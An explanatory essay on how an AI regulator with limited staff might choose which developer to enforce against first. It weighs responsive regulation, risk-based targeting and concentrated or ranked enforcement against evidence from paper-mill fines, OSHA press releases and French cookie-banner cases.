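# How AI regulators should choose which developer to enforce against first

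## The choice a regulator faces and the main ways to make it

Regulators often find more firms breaking a rule than they can take to court. Pollution, fishing and tax agencies have had this problem for decades. AI regulators now have it too, because developers tend to release similar products within months of each other, and a dangerous capability in one product is often present in its rivals. When several firms appear to be breaking the same rule, the first target is the firm against which the regulator opens its first formal case. The selection rule is the principle, stated or unstated, by which the regulator picks that firm. Any such principle results in selective enforcement, which means acting against some apparent violators and not against others in a similar position.

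In a hypothetical case, six companies offer chatbots in the same country. Each chatbot will turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image if a user asks, and national law forbids companies to supply such images. The regulator has eight investigators, enough for one full investigation at a time. The largest company accounts for most of the images. Another company has ignored two letters from the regulator. The regulator also holds a leaked memo from a small company, in which managers discuss the problem and decide to leave it alone. Little distinguishes the other three companies.

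A regulator that acted against all six companies at once would build six weak cases. Each company has its own model, filters and records, so proof against one is not proof against another, and each can hire lawyers and appeal. Regulators in older fields can face far more violators. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a survey of the economics of environmental enforcement, reports an official American estimate that 65 per cent of regulated sources may have been exceeding their air pollution limits. No agency could take that many to court. Enforcement is also not always worth the money. In one study the survey describes, preventing the spill of one more gallon of oil in US coastal waters cost $5.50, including $1.52 for extra Coast Guard patrols.

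Doing nothing also does harm, because the images keep coming and any company that has paid for better filters may lose customers to rivals that have not. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports an estimate that Chester Bowles based on his time at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. He thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only while the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. This is an administrator's rule of thumb, and the percentages should not be applied to chatbots. But if a regulator never acts, firms that would obey under a credible threat of enforcement may still stop doing so.

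### How one case deters

Specific deterrence is a sanction's effect on the later conduct of the firm that receives it, and general deterrence is its effect on the conduct of other firms. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed the evidence, most of it American, and found both effects substantial. In the chatbot case, a sanction against one of the six companies can influence the other five only through general deterrence, so much of the value of the first enforcement action may come from its effect on them.

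The standard account of why a firm obeys treats breaking the law as a gamble. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, his Nobel lecture in economics, recalled driving late to a student's examination at Columbia University in the 1960s. He weighed the chance of a parking ticket, the size of the fine and the price of a car park, and left the car illegally on the street. (He got no ticket.) For a firm, Heyes writes the same calculation as a condition. The firm complies only if

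c ≤ π × P

where c is the cost of complying, which is also what the firm gains by violating, π is the probability that the regulator catches and punishes a violation, and P is the penalty. The condition holds for a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that treats a one-in-ten chance of losing €20 million as no better or worse than a certain loss of €2 million.

If a proper filter would cost each of the six chatbot companies €3 million and the fine is €20 million, a company complies when it thinks its chance of being fined is at least 15 per cent. If the regulator picks one of the six at random and always wins, each company's chance is about 17 per cent, so all six comply. If everyone knows that the regulator will pursue the largest company, that company is almost certain to be fined and the other five face no risk until the case is over. With a single case, the companies' chances of being fined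 add up to a fixed total, and the selection rule determines how that total is divided among them. However, a regulator that concentrates on one company after another can sometimes benefit from being predictable.

Heyes adds that firms differ in what compliance costs them, so at a given expected penalty, those that can comply cheaply do so and the rest risk the penalty. Heyes also points out that once a firm has decided to violate, the size of its violation depends on how fast the penalty rises with that size, not on how large the penalty is. A flat fine of €20 million, for example, gives a company no reason to cut 10,000 illegal images to 1,000.

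Real firms are less attentive than this. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2014), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, concluded that most firms already comply for other reasons. News of a penalty elsewhere mainly reassures them that compliance is not foolish and reminds them to check their own routines. If AI developers are similar, much of a first case's effect will be on firms that were already inclined to comply. That effect is still valuable, because Bowles's 75 per cent are the firms that need the reassurance.

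### Responsive regulation and the least cooperative firm

Legal scholar Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate only against firms that do not cooperate. They wrote their book amid a long debate between people who thought firms obey only when threatened and people who thought gentle persuasion works.

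Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the available measures in an enforcement pyramid. The base is persuasion, which regulators use most. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence to operate. The middle levels matter because a regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the stations know this.

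The logic of the pyramid comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. The firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to go easy or punish. If they meet only once, the firm does better by evading and the regulator does better by punishing, whatever the other does. The result is evasion and litigation, which is worse for both than cooperation. Repeated meetings change their incentives, because each side can respond to the other's last move. A regulator playing tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, punishes as soon as the firm cheats, and cooperates again as soon as the firm does. This means a persistent cheat can exploit the regulator's leniency only once, and a firm that reforms benefits almost immediately.

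Braithwaite drew a second argument from his fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and it doesn't assume that firms are calculating. He met managers who did expensive things for their residents or workers when no penalty threatened, and who resented inspectors who assumed the worst of them. Punishment as a first resort spoils that goodwill. It also takes up inspectors' time, and a punitive mines inspectorate ends up spending more of it in court than in the mines.

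Ayres and Braithwaite's theory implies an order for enforcement, though they do not rank firms for prosecution. All six chatbot companies get a letter and a chance to fix their filters, and the company that has ignored two letters moves up the enforcement pyramid first, even if it produces only a small share of the images. According to Baldwin and Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that this approach deals mildly with a firm that causes widespread harm as long as it cooperates, but severely with a firm that commits a minor breach and resists.

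Tit-for-tat also works only if the regulator will deal with the firm again. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once, such as a foreign customs offender passing through. A small developer with no office in the country and a product it may withdraw next year is close to being such a firm. Ayres and Braithwaite add that automatic punishment does not solve the problem, since the state has the resources to use it only for the most serious offences.

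For the choice of a first target, the larger gap is that the game has only two players, so a firm's reason to behave comes from its own history with the regulator and not from watching what happens to other firms. Ayres and Braithwaite do consider the firms that are watching when they advise escalating in public to make an example of a cheat, and they trust the industry grapevine to spread the news. They suggest that an agency might get "enormous mileage" from a single famous victory over a powerful corporation, and warn that a defeat in court on the first use of a great power would do corresponding damage. These are conjectures, and the book presents several of them as such, calling for research into how agencies pick the "right case". *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy's chance of success in the wider community of regulated parties depends on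 whether the regulator has built a lasting capacity to bring the law and people's moral views into line.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, of the London School of Economics, keep much of the pyramid and widen what the regulator responds to. Besides a firm's record of compliance they name five things:

- the firm's own culture and habits of thought
- the institutions around the regulator, including its budget and other agencies with overlapping powers
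- the ways in which different enforcement tools help or hinder one another
- evidence on whether the regulator's own programme is working
- change in any of these

Their evidence comes largely from fifty interviews at the British environment and farming ministry in 2005. In one episode, prosecutions under vague rules on uncultivated land led to bitter litigation, and the National Farmers' Union and farmers in general stopped cooperating. The ministry then struggled to advise and educate farmers, which is the work that the base of the pyramid depends on. An AI regulator that brings its first case under an untested statute also risks losing the cooperation of developers it has not accused of anything.

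Baldwin and Black also say a regulator may start high on the pyramid when the possible harm may be catastrophic, or when it may already know that firms of a certain type ignore advice. Their reply therefore covers firms other than the one facing enforcement, and it lets the regulator act without waiting for a second or third encounter. However, it produces a long list of questions and no ranking. Baldwin and Black raise the concern that so much analysis may exceed realistic limits of time and money, and an agency with eight investigators would reach those limits quickly. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, also concedes that the theory behind the pyramid requires a big stick at the top and that big sticks are expensive.

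### Risk-based regulation and the most harmful firm

The British government moved towards a different principle in the 2000s. In March 2005 the Hampton Review recommended that all regulatory agencies adopt risk-based regulation, which allocates effort by the probability and size of the harm each firm may cause. Value added tax inspectors, for example, used to visit premises routinely, whatever a firm's size or record. Under the new system the tax authority rated each firm by how likely it was to break the rules and how much a breach would matter.

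In the chatbot case, the regulator would multiply the number of illegal images each company produces by the chance that it will leave its filters as they are. Suppose the largest company produces 90,000 illegal images a month and that chance is 50 per cent. The expected harm is 45,000 images a month. The company that ignored the letters is almost sure to do nothing, say 95 per cent, but it produces only 2,000 images a month, so the expected harm is 1,900. The regulator would therefore enforce against the largest company first, even if its lawyers have been polite.

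This answer is clear, and it forces managers to state and defend which risks they will leave alone. But Baldwin and Black doubt that tackling the highest risk is always the best use of money, because the same sum might remove more risk elsewhere. If the largest company would fight for five years before changing anything, the same eight investigators might get rid of more images by pursuing smaller firms that would comply in a month.

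Scoring can also neglect the firms at the bottom of the ranking, which Baldwin and Black call the "forgotten offenders". A firm that knows it will never reach the top of the list has a π close to zero, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Scoring works best on dangers the regulator already knows about, so a new entrant with no record may not appear in the ranking. The method also assesses firms one by one, with little attention to how the regulator might raise compliance across the whole industry. To address some of these problems, Baldwin and Black suggest adding some random inspections, which Hampton also favoured.

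### Rival selection rules

Responsive regulation and risk-based regulation each imply one selection rule, and the two already disagree about the six chatbot companies. Four more rules are in contention. The best reasons for all six are these:

- Greatest harm. Pursuing the firm that does the most damage achieves something even if no other firm takes any notice.
- Greatest defiance. The firm has had its chance to comply, so a sanction is easier to justify, and firms that answered their letters can see that cooperation paid.
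- Strongest case. A regulator that loses its first case weakens every threat it makes afterwards, while a win can settle what the law means for everyone. This points to the small company with the memo.
- Greatest effect on others. An exemplary case is one that a regulator brings partly to change the conduct of firms that are not party to it. Where most violators will never face a case of their own, a regulator may do the most good by choosing the firm whose fate the others follow most closely.
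- Random choice. No firm can work out in advance that it is safe, and none can easily complain that the regulator picked it out of spite or politics.
- Questioning every firm before choosing. An information request is a formal demand that a firm answer questions or hand over documents, usually on pain of a fine. Six requests cost far less than six investigations, and the replies help to show who causes the most harm, who stonewalls and where the evidence is good, so a regulator can take this step before applying any of the other five rules.

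## What fines on one firm did to other firms

Spillover, the change in other firms' compliance after a regulator sanctions one firm, is hard to measure. Regulators do not pick their targets at random, and other firms may improve at the same time for unrelated reasons, such as a slump that cuts production or a press campaign. A researcher needs violation records for many firms, including some the regulator left alone, and an estimate of what all of them would have done without the sanction. Data on American factories and workplaces come closest to meeting these conditions. Data-protection law has more in common with AI regulation, but the evidence from it is weaker.

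### Mills that paid no fine

Large American pulp and paper mills must report their discharges into rivers every month, whether or not an inspector has visited. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses these reports to study 217 mills in 23 jurisdictions. State agencies ran 15 of the jurisdictions, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the rest. The data cover 1988 to 1996 and include 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

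To separate specific from general deterrence, Shimshack and Ward asked two questions about each mill in each month. Had the regulator fined any mill in the jurisdiction during the past year? Had it fined this particular mill? In simplified form, a mill's tendency to violate is

a × (any mill fined) + b × (this mill fined) + other influences

where each bracket equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both terms apply to the mill that paid the fine, and only the first applies to the others. So a measures the response that all the mills share, and b measures any extra response from the mill that paid. The other influences include inspections, the mill's size and type, its past emissions, the season, the state and local unemployment.

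The statewide effect of a fine (a) was clear, with an estimate of −0.51. The estimate for the extra effect on the fined mill (b) was −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shimshack and Ward then used the model to predict violations with and without each fine. On average, one additional fine cut the probability of a violation across the state by about 64 per cent in the following year, with reductions ranging from 31 to 75 per cent depending on the state. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the average only to 67 per cent. In the second year the reduction was about 27 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

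The average jurisdiction had nine or ten mills, so most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined. The improvement was modest in absolute terms, because only slightly more than 2 per cent of mills were in violation in an average month. A fall of two thirds means that a handful of mills maintained their equipment better or watched it more closely.

Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that a mill does not know how strict its regulator is and judges this from the regulator's recent actions. On this account, a fine on any mill raises every mill's estimate of the chance of punishment (π in the deterrence condition), and the estimate falls again if later violations go unpunished. Formal notices and administrative orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. An additional inspection reduced violations, but much less than an additional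 fine did. A 10 per cent larger fine was associated with only about 1 per cent fewer violations.

The mills reported their own pollution, so after one was fined, the others might have hidden theirs instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward compared reports from months with and without an inspector on site and found no significant difference. False reports can also send employees to prison. The timing of fines is a harder problem, because a regulator that issues one may also be getting stricter in ways the data do not capture. If it tends to fine after an unusually bad spell, some of the improvement would have come anyway. All 24 fines came from just eight of the 23 authorities. The study is good evidence that other firms react to a fine, but weaker evidence of how strongly they react.

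### Publicity with the fine held constant

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studies a setting much closer to an experiment. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a national rule that its regional offices would issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The release named the employer, described the violations, and went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA told its staff about the threshold but not the public.

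Because the cutoff was secret, employers could not aim for a penalty just below it. Workplaces with $39,000 in penalties are therefore similar, on average, to those with $41,000, and the workplaces near them are similar too. If inspectors later find fewer violations near the workplaces with $41,000 in penalties than near those with $39,000, the publicity is the likely cause.

OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly. According to the appendix to Johnson's study, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson examined 9,761 later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres. Near workplaces just over the threshold, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection, against an average of 2.3. Since only about 24 in 100 cases produced an extra press release, the implied effect of each release is 0.40 ÷ 0.24,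 or about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73 per cent.

Dividing by 0.24 also magnifies the uncertainty. The standard error on the 1.7 is 0.64, so the true effect could be as small as 0.4 violations per inspection or large enough to remove nearly all of them. The estimates for wider circles, each of which includes the smaller ones, are lower and somewhat more precise:

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate fall |
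|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 36% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), cites earlier research which found that an inspection leads to 48 per cent fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. A press release can have a far larger total effect because it influences many workplaces at once. But in a draft that Johnson circulated in 2017, the figure was "at least 40", even though the estimated effect within 5 kilometres was the same 1.7 violations. The multiple therefore depends heavily on what goes into the calculation. Even 40 extra inspections would be a lot for OSHA, since it and its state counterparts inspected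 fewer than 1 per cent of the workplaces they covered in 2016.

Workplaces near OSHA's threshold all faced penalties of roughly the same size, so Johnson measured the effect of publicity, not of fining. Similar penalties had a much larger effect when OSHA also told the newspapers. This is consistent with the findings on the mills, where Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal notices without fines.

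About half of the fall in violations that Johnson found involved safety standards that the publicised workplace had not broken, so other employers did more than fix the faults they had read about. Inspectors were still finding fewer violations in the third year, although the estimates for separate periods are rough. The effect was large in areas with many unionised workplaces, even at workplaces without a union of their own, and almost exactly zero in areas with few. Johnson infers that employers improved safety because they feared what workers might do with the news, such as demanding safer conditions or higher pay.

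### What managers noticed

Thornton and colleagues chose eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000 and telephoned 233 firms in the same industries and states. In one case, a court had sentenced the vice-president of a Denver electroplating company to 12 months in jail after the company ignored 56 warnings over ten years. Interviewers described the local case to the managers in charge of environmental compliance and asked whether they had heard of it.

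Only 42 per cent of the managers had heard of the case before it was described to them. The median manager could recall eight fines anywhere in the United States over the previous year or two, although regulators in Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of the managers willing to estimate the fine in the case, 68 per cent guessed too low by a factor of about ten. Managers who follow enforcement this loosely are not carefully calculating the expected penalty, π × P.

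Still, 89 per cent of respondents remembered a fine on some other company, and 63 per cent reported that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led their firm to act. The most common response was to review the firm's environmental programme, which 57 per cent had done, and about a third had put in new equipment. The question covered any penalty at any time, so these figures do not show how many firms responded to the leading case. With some further assumptions, Thornton and colleagues estimate that between 10 and 20 per cent did.

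Managers who recognised the leading case were no more likely to have acted than those who did not. Managers who could describe particular examples of punishment were more likely to have acted, but remembering those examples may not have been the cause, since a cautious manager may both read about prosecutions and take precautions.

Both results can be true, although this effect looks much smaller than Shimshack and Ward's. If 2 per cent of firms are in violation in a given month, a response from one firm in ten could remove most of the violations, provided that those responding included the firms most likely to break the rules. The survey cannot show whether they did, but Thornton and colleagues suspect that most of the firms that responded were already trying to comply.

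Of the surveyed managers who could put a figure on a penalty they remembered, 43 per cent named a fine of $1 million or more. Thornton and colleagues also checked the press coverage of forty EPA announcements and found that wide coverage usually required a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence of more than 41 months. In an industry of small firms with part-time environmental staff, a penalty meant to deter others has to be extreme before most firms hear about it.

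The same researchers also held long interviews with managers at chemical and electroplating plants. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) concluded that the overall effect of years of inspection and enforcement was "far more important" than any single penalty, whether against the manager's own firm or another. On this view, a first case is valuable mainly as the beginning of a series. A regulator that wins one famous case and then stops would soon lose most of the benefit, as Shimshack and Ward's model also predicts.

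### Cookie banners after the French fines

Some of the first companies that data-protection regulators enforced against were the largest technology companies in the world. At the end of 2021, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million over cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Both companies, like thousands of other websites, let visitors accept cookies with one click but made it harder to refuse them.

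*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) checked whether those other websites changed. (The GDPR is the EU's general data-protection law.) The study replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 countries at 25 dates between 2018 and 2024, and used software to look for a button that rejects cookies. Among sites that displayed a banner throughout, the share with such a button rose from 3 per cent to 31 per cent.

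In France, the number of compliant sites rose by 16 per cent by March 2022, within three months of the fines, and by a further 22 per cent by September. There was no similar rise after the CNIL's written recommendation in January 2020 or after its grace period ended in March 2021. Dimova and colleagues conclude that the case against Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, probably caused much of the increase.

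The French result is uncertain. The researchers crawled 500 French sites, but their percentages are based on only the 81 that had a detectable banner throughout. The study has no control group, and reject buttons spread across much of Europe during 2022. They spread even faster in 2024, when no single case could explain it. The campaign group noyb was also active in this period. In May 2021 it filed complaints about 500 websites that used banners from one supplier, after contacting the owners directly, and by August 42 per cent of those sites had fixed the problem. One of the study's five authors works for the CNIL, which has an interest in the answer. The CNIL (2025) itself accepts that a sound assessment of the law's effects needs evidence of what would have happened without the law.

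Some French sites added the button only after April 2022, when Google announced that it would redesign its banner. They may have been copying Google without thinking much about the CNIL. This would still be spillover, but it would depend on the first target being a firm that others imitate and on that firm complying quickly.

Comparisons between countries are just as ambiguous. Compliance was higher where the national authority had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42). The link with published guidance was stronger (0.62), although guidance alone seemed to do little in France. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases and no national guidance, yet by 2024, 43 per cent of its banners had a reject button, the same share as in Spain, whose authority had dealt with 74 cases. Dimova and colleagues suggest that Slovakia may have benefited from enforcement elsewhere, but the figures are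 also consistent with the number of cases mattering very little.

Two other studies of data protection leave it unclear whether fines on one firm changed what other firms did. According to *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), the spread of reject buttons is "likely" due to the French fines, but this is an interpretation of the trend that the study did not test. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) found that website visits were weakest, relative to what the researchers expected, around the time of an earlier French fine on Google, of €50 million in January 2019. The researchers could not separate the fine's effect from a decline that was already under way, and visits are a poor measure of compliance.

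Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports a comparison of web tracking in ten jurisdictions. Brazil and India have consent rules similar to Europe's on paper, but their tracking levels are much closer to those of places without such rules than to those of Germany and Spain, the two jurisdictions the researchers class as high-enforcement. This suggests that enforcement matters in general, but a comparison at a single point in time cannot show whether fining one firm changed how others behaved.

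The evidence that fines changed the firms that paid them is mixed. *EU privacy rules spur platforms' behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says* (Newman, 2026) reports that Bertrand du Marais, a CNIL commissioner, said fines have clearly changed how large platforms behave. But in September 2025 the CNIL fined Google a record €325 million, again for breaking the rules on cookies.

### How AI developers differ from paper mills

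The 217 mills in the study responded to fines within their own jurisdictions, which had nine or ten mills on average, so spillover evidently does not require hundreds of firms. Only about a dozen companies develop the most capable AI models, which makes the effect harder to measure, because no statistical method will separate one fine from everything else that happened to them that year. An AI regulator could more simply test every rival's product before the case and again afterwards.

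Rivalry among AI developers and the press attention they receive should strengthen spillover. Most managers in the American survey had never heard of the leading case in their industry, whereas a large AI developer would almost certainly hear of a penalty against a direct competitor. However, recognising the leading case made no measurable difference to what the surveyed firms did, so hearing about a penalty may not be enough to change a developer's behaviour.

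The novelty of AI regulation probably also strengthens a fine's effect on other developers. Thornton and colleagues carried out their survey more than 25 years after serious environmental enforcement began in the United States, when managers already took it for granted. They warn that their results are weak evidence about the early stages of a regulatory programme, when a publicised penalty may add much more. Shimshack and Ward's account of learning supports the same conclusion. A firm that has watched a regulator for decades will barely revise its opinion after one more fine, but a developer that has never seen an AI regulator fine anyone has very little other evidence to judge by. For the same reason, losing the first case would do more damage than losing a later one.

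#### Slow cases

A fine deters other firms less when it comes slowly. At the mills, fines came on average a little over five months after the violation, and most of the deterrent effect came in the year after the fine. An AI case that takes three years will end with a penalty for a product the developer has already replaced, and in the meantime the developer's rivals will not know whether the regulator can win.

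Publicly announcing a case when it opens might deter other developers sooner, but neither American study tests this. The mills did not respond to formal notices that carried no fine, and OSHA's press releases reported penalties it had already issued. A regulator that can quickly impose interim measures, such as a temporary order to switch off a feature, has a better chance of deterring the other developers in time.

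#### Disputed rules

A paper mill's permit sets a numeric limit, and its managers can check each month whether they have exceeded it. Many AI rules instead require something like adequate safeguards. If a regulator fines one developer for inadequate safeguards, every rival can decide that its own are better, and rivals can reasonably wait for the outcome of any appeal before changing their safeguards.

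An enforcement case can also end a dispute about what the law requires. European data-protection authorities disagreed about whether the buttons for accepting and rejecting cookies had to appear on the same screen. The French fines penalised sites that made users click through to another screen to reject them. The fix was cheap, and anyone who opened the page could see whether a site had made it. An AI case will probably influence other developers more if the regulator can describe the breach as precisely, for example by publishing the prompts it used and the share of them that produced illegal images. A general finding that a company managed its risks badly gives other developers much less to act on.

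#### Small penalties

A fine can deter a company even if it amounts to only a few hours of revenue. The average fine in the mill study was $48,000, which cannot have been much to a large paper mill, and the workplace penalties were of a similar size. The deterrence condition does not include revenue, so even a company that earns billions can have reason to avoid a fine that exceeds the cost of a better filter.

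A fine on one developer should change other developers' behavior most when the violation is cheap to fix, and least when it is profitable, such as when customers pay for the dangerous capability itself. A mill gains little from poor maintenance, but a developer that removes a popular feature may lose users to any competitor that keeps it, so complying could cost it many times the fine. Google's repeated cookie penalties may be an example, since tracking is valuable to an advertising company.

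Gunningham and colleagues found that deterrence of any kind worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 mills, found that plants owned by larger companies reacted less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. In the telephone survey, firms with at least 100 employees were more likely than smaller ones to have taken some action after hearing of a penalty elsewhere. These findings are too inconsistent to support a prediction about companies as large as the leading AI developers, but they suggest that a formal case will affect such companies more than routine contact with a regulator.

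#### Who acts on the news

Johnson's result on unions is perhaps the most important one for AI, because it means publicity alone may do nothing. Someone has to be able to use the news against firms that have not yet faced a case. For AI developers, this could be business customers who ask whether a product has the same fault, app stores that can remove it, or engineers who can easily find another job. These studies did not measure whether such groups would have the effect that unions had. The effect of a first case may spread further if it concerns a danger that customers dislike, such as leaked business data, than if it concerns a feature they enjoy.

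By 2024 about 40 per cent of the websites in the cookie study used a banner made by a specialist company. One of these companies could have fixed thousands of sites with a single change, but Dimova and colleagues found that the companies hardly responded to enforcement, which regulators usually directed at website owners. Many AI products likewise run on a model that another company developed, so a regulator that fines the company behind an app should not assume that the model's developer will change anything.

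#### Firms that think they are different

A rival will react to a case only if it thinks the same could happen to it. The lawyer Daniel Felz described how companies responded to an early French fine on Google. The amount startled them at first, but the shock wore off and a number of them decided that Google was a special case, reasoning that "we're not Google or Facebook". When the Bavarian authority announced that it was considering fining several companies over cookies, Felz thought that firms might have to reconsider, because none of those companies seemed to be in Google's line of business.

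Enforcing against the largest firm first attracts the most attention, but other firms can also most easily dismiss that firm as an exception. OSHA's press releases had their greatest effect on workplaces in the same sector and within a few kilometres of the one named, whose managers would have found it hard to argue that their situation was different. The nearest equivalent target in AI is probably a developer whose product, customers and safeguards resemble those of most of its competitors. However, many French websites did add a reject button after the fines on two very large firms. If they did so because Google had changed its design, the largest firm may still be the better choice where others tend to copy it.

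## Why pursuing a few firms can deter more than pursuing all

Several economic models show that a regulator with a small budget can waste it by dividing its attention evenly among all the firms that seem to be breaking a rule, as it might do to be fair. When every firm faces the same slight risk of a penalty, that risk may be too small to change any firm's behavior. If the regulator instead concentrates the risk on a few firms, those few may comply, and the others behave no worse than before.

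### Concentrating investigations on a few firms

Suppose ten developers each gain €35 million a year by leaving out a safeguard the law requires. The penalty is €100 million. The regulator cannot tell whether a product has the safeguard without a full examination, and it has staff for two examinations a year.

If the regulator picks two of the ten developers at random, each faces a 20 per cent chance of the penalty, an expected cost of €20 million. Violating is worth €35 million, so nobody complies.

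Now suppose the regulator announces that it will choose both targets from a pool of five named developers. Each faces a 40 per cent chance of the penalty, which is an expected cost of €40 million, so all five comply. The five outside the pool face no risk and carry on violating, as they would have anyway. Five is the largest pool that works, because with six the expected penalty would be only about €33 million.

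*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) makes the same point about tax returns. A false deduction saves each taxpayer $100, the penalty is $1,000, and the authority can audit 6 per cent of returns. Everyone cheats, since the expected penalty is only $60. If the authority instead audits 12 per cent of the people whose surnames begin with A to M, and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half of the population rises to $120 and they stop cheating.

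Lando and Shavell's general result depends on the probability of punishment that produces the most deterrence per investigator. For the ten developers, this is 35 per cent, the lowest probability that makes any of them comply. A regulator with too few staff to give every firm that probability does best to give it to as many firms as it can and ignore the rest. With four examinations a year, the regulator in the example could give all ten developers a 40 per cent chance of the penalty and would have no reason to treat them differently. If firms differ in what they gain from breaking the rules, two levels of enforcement can still be better than one even with more staff, but they prove that a regulator never needs more than two.

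*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) reaches similar conclusions about policing. It also shows that whether concentration is a mistake depends on how much different people gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that eight of the ten developers gain only €15 million and the other two gain €90 million. Treating all ten equally, with an expected penalty of €20 million each, now persuades eight to comply. A randomly chosen pool of five would contain about four of those eight, so concentrating on it would reduce the number of compliant developers from eight to about four. Concentration helps when many firms gain somewhat more than the penalty they would expect under equal treatment. A regulator therefore needs at least a rough idea of what the violation is worth to them.

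Eeckhout and colleagues studied speed checks in Eastern Flanders, Belgium, where between 2000 and 2003 the police announced in advance some of the stretches of road they would check with radar, and in which part of the day. On the two main motorways, an announcement raised a driver's chance of passing a radar from 1 or 2 per cent to between 20 and 24 per cent. The share of drivers speeding fell by between 5 and 19 per cent, depending on the road and the statistical method. On a third, shorter road the effect was smaller, and it was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers allowed for traffic and the time of year.

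Drivers responded only slightly to a more than tenfold increase in the risk of being caught. The study also could not compare the crackdowns with the same checks spread evenly, because the police had no record of speeding when the radar was off. It shows that drivers respond to announced crackdowns, but the claim that concentrating enforcement reduces total violations rests mainly on theory.

That theory depends on several conditions. The regulator has to announce the pool. If it secretly chose five of the ten developers, each would estimate a 50 per cent chance of being in the pool and a 40 per cent chance of an examination if it was, or the original 20 per cent overall. Firms must also find it hard to leave the pool. If the regulator defines the pool as developers with more than a million users, a developer slightly above that threshold could split its product in two to get below it. And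 Lando and Shavell find no advantage in concentration if the regulator can hire as many investigators as it likes at a constant cost, because any level of enforcement worth paying for in one group is then worth paying for in every group. Few agencies can hire that freely in the short run, and people who can examine an AI model are hard to recruit.

Unlike drivers or taxpayers, a developer that complies may lose users to its five competitors outside the pool. If this raises the value of violating from €35 million to €45 million, an expected penalty of €40 million no longer deters it, and the regulator has to shrink the pool to four.

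### Announcing an order

An examination uses up the regulator's time even if the firm has complied. But some violations are visible from outside. Anyone can type requests into a chatbot and see whether it produces illegal images. In these cases the regulator is limited by its capacity to build a formal case and defend it in court, and a firm that complies uses none of that capacity. The Belgian police were in a similar position, because their budget limited how many tickets they could issue, while the radar cost almost nothing to run. Eeckhout and colleagues show that crackdowns are worthwhile in more situations when the capacity to punish is limited than when the capacity to monitor is.

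The same ten developers might instead face a regulator that can see every violation but can bring only one case a year. If all ten are violating and the regulator picks one at random, each faces an expected penalty of €10 million, so all ten continue. If nine are complying, the tenth is certain to face the case if it violates, so it complies too. Universal violation and universal compliance therefore both persist once established. A developer will violate if it expects just two others to do so, because a one-in-three chance of losing €100 million is an expected penalty of about €33 million, slightly less than the €35 million it gains by violating.

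In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman (2009) compares enforcement to keeping order in a school class. A teacher can give full attention to one child throwing spitballs but not to each of eight, so the same class and teacher may settle into either good or bad behaviour.

The regulator can rule out the bad outcome by publishing a list that ranks the developers from 1 to 10 and promising to pursue whichever violator is highest on it. The developers then reason as follows:

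1. Developer 1 knows that if it violates, the regulator will pursue it, whatever the others do. It would gain €35 million and pay €100 million, so it complies.
2. Developer 2 can work this out. With Developer 1 complying, Developer 2 would be the highest-ranked violator and would also lose €65 million on balance, so it complies.
3. Developer 3 expects the two above it to comply, which puts it in the same position. The argument continues down to Developer 10, which would be the only violator left.

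Suppose a regulator can bring only one case and shows ten firms a list of the order in which it will pursue them. All ten comply, and the regulator never has to bring the case. As soon as one firm complies, the threat moves to the next firm on the list, whereas naming a single target would leave the other nine safe.

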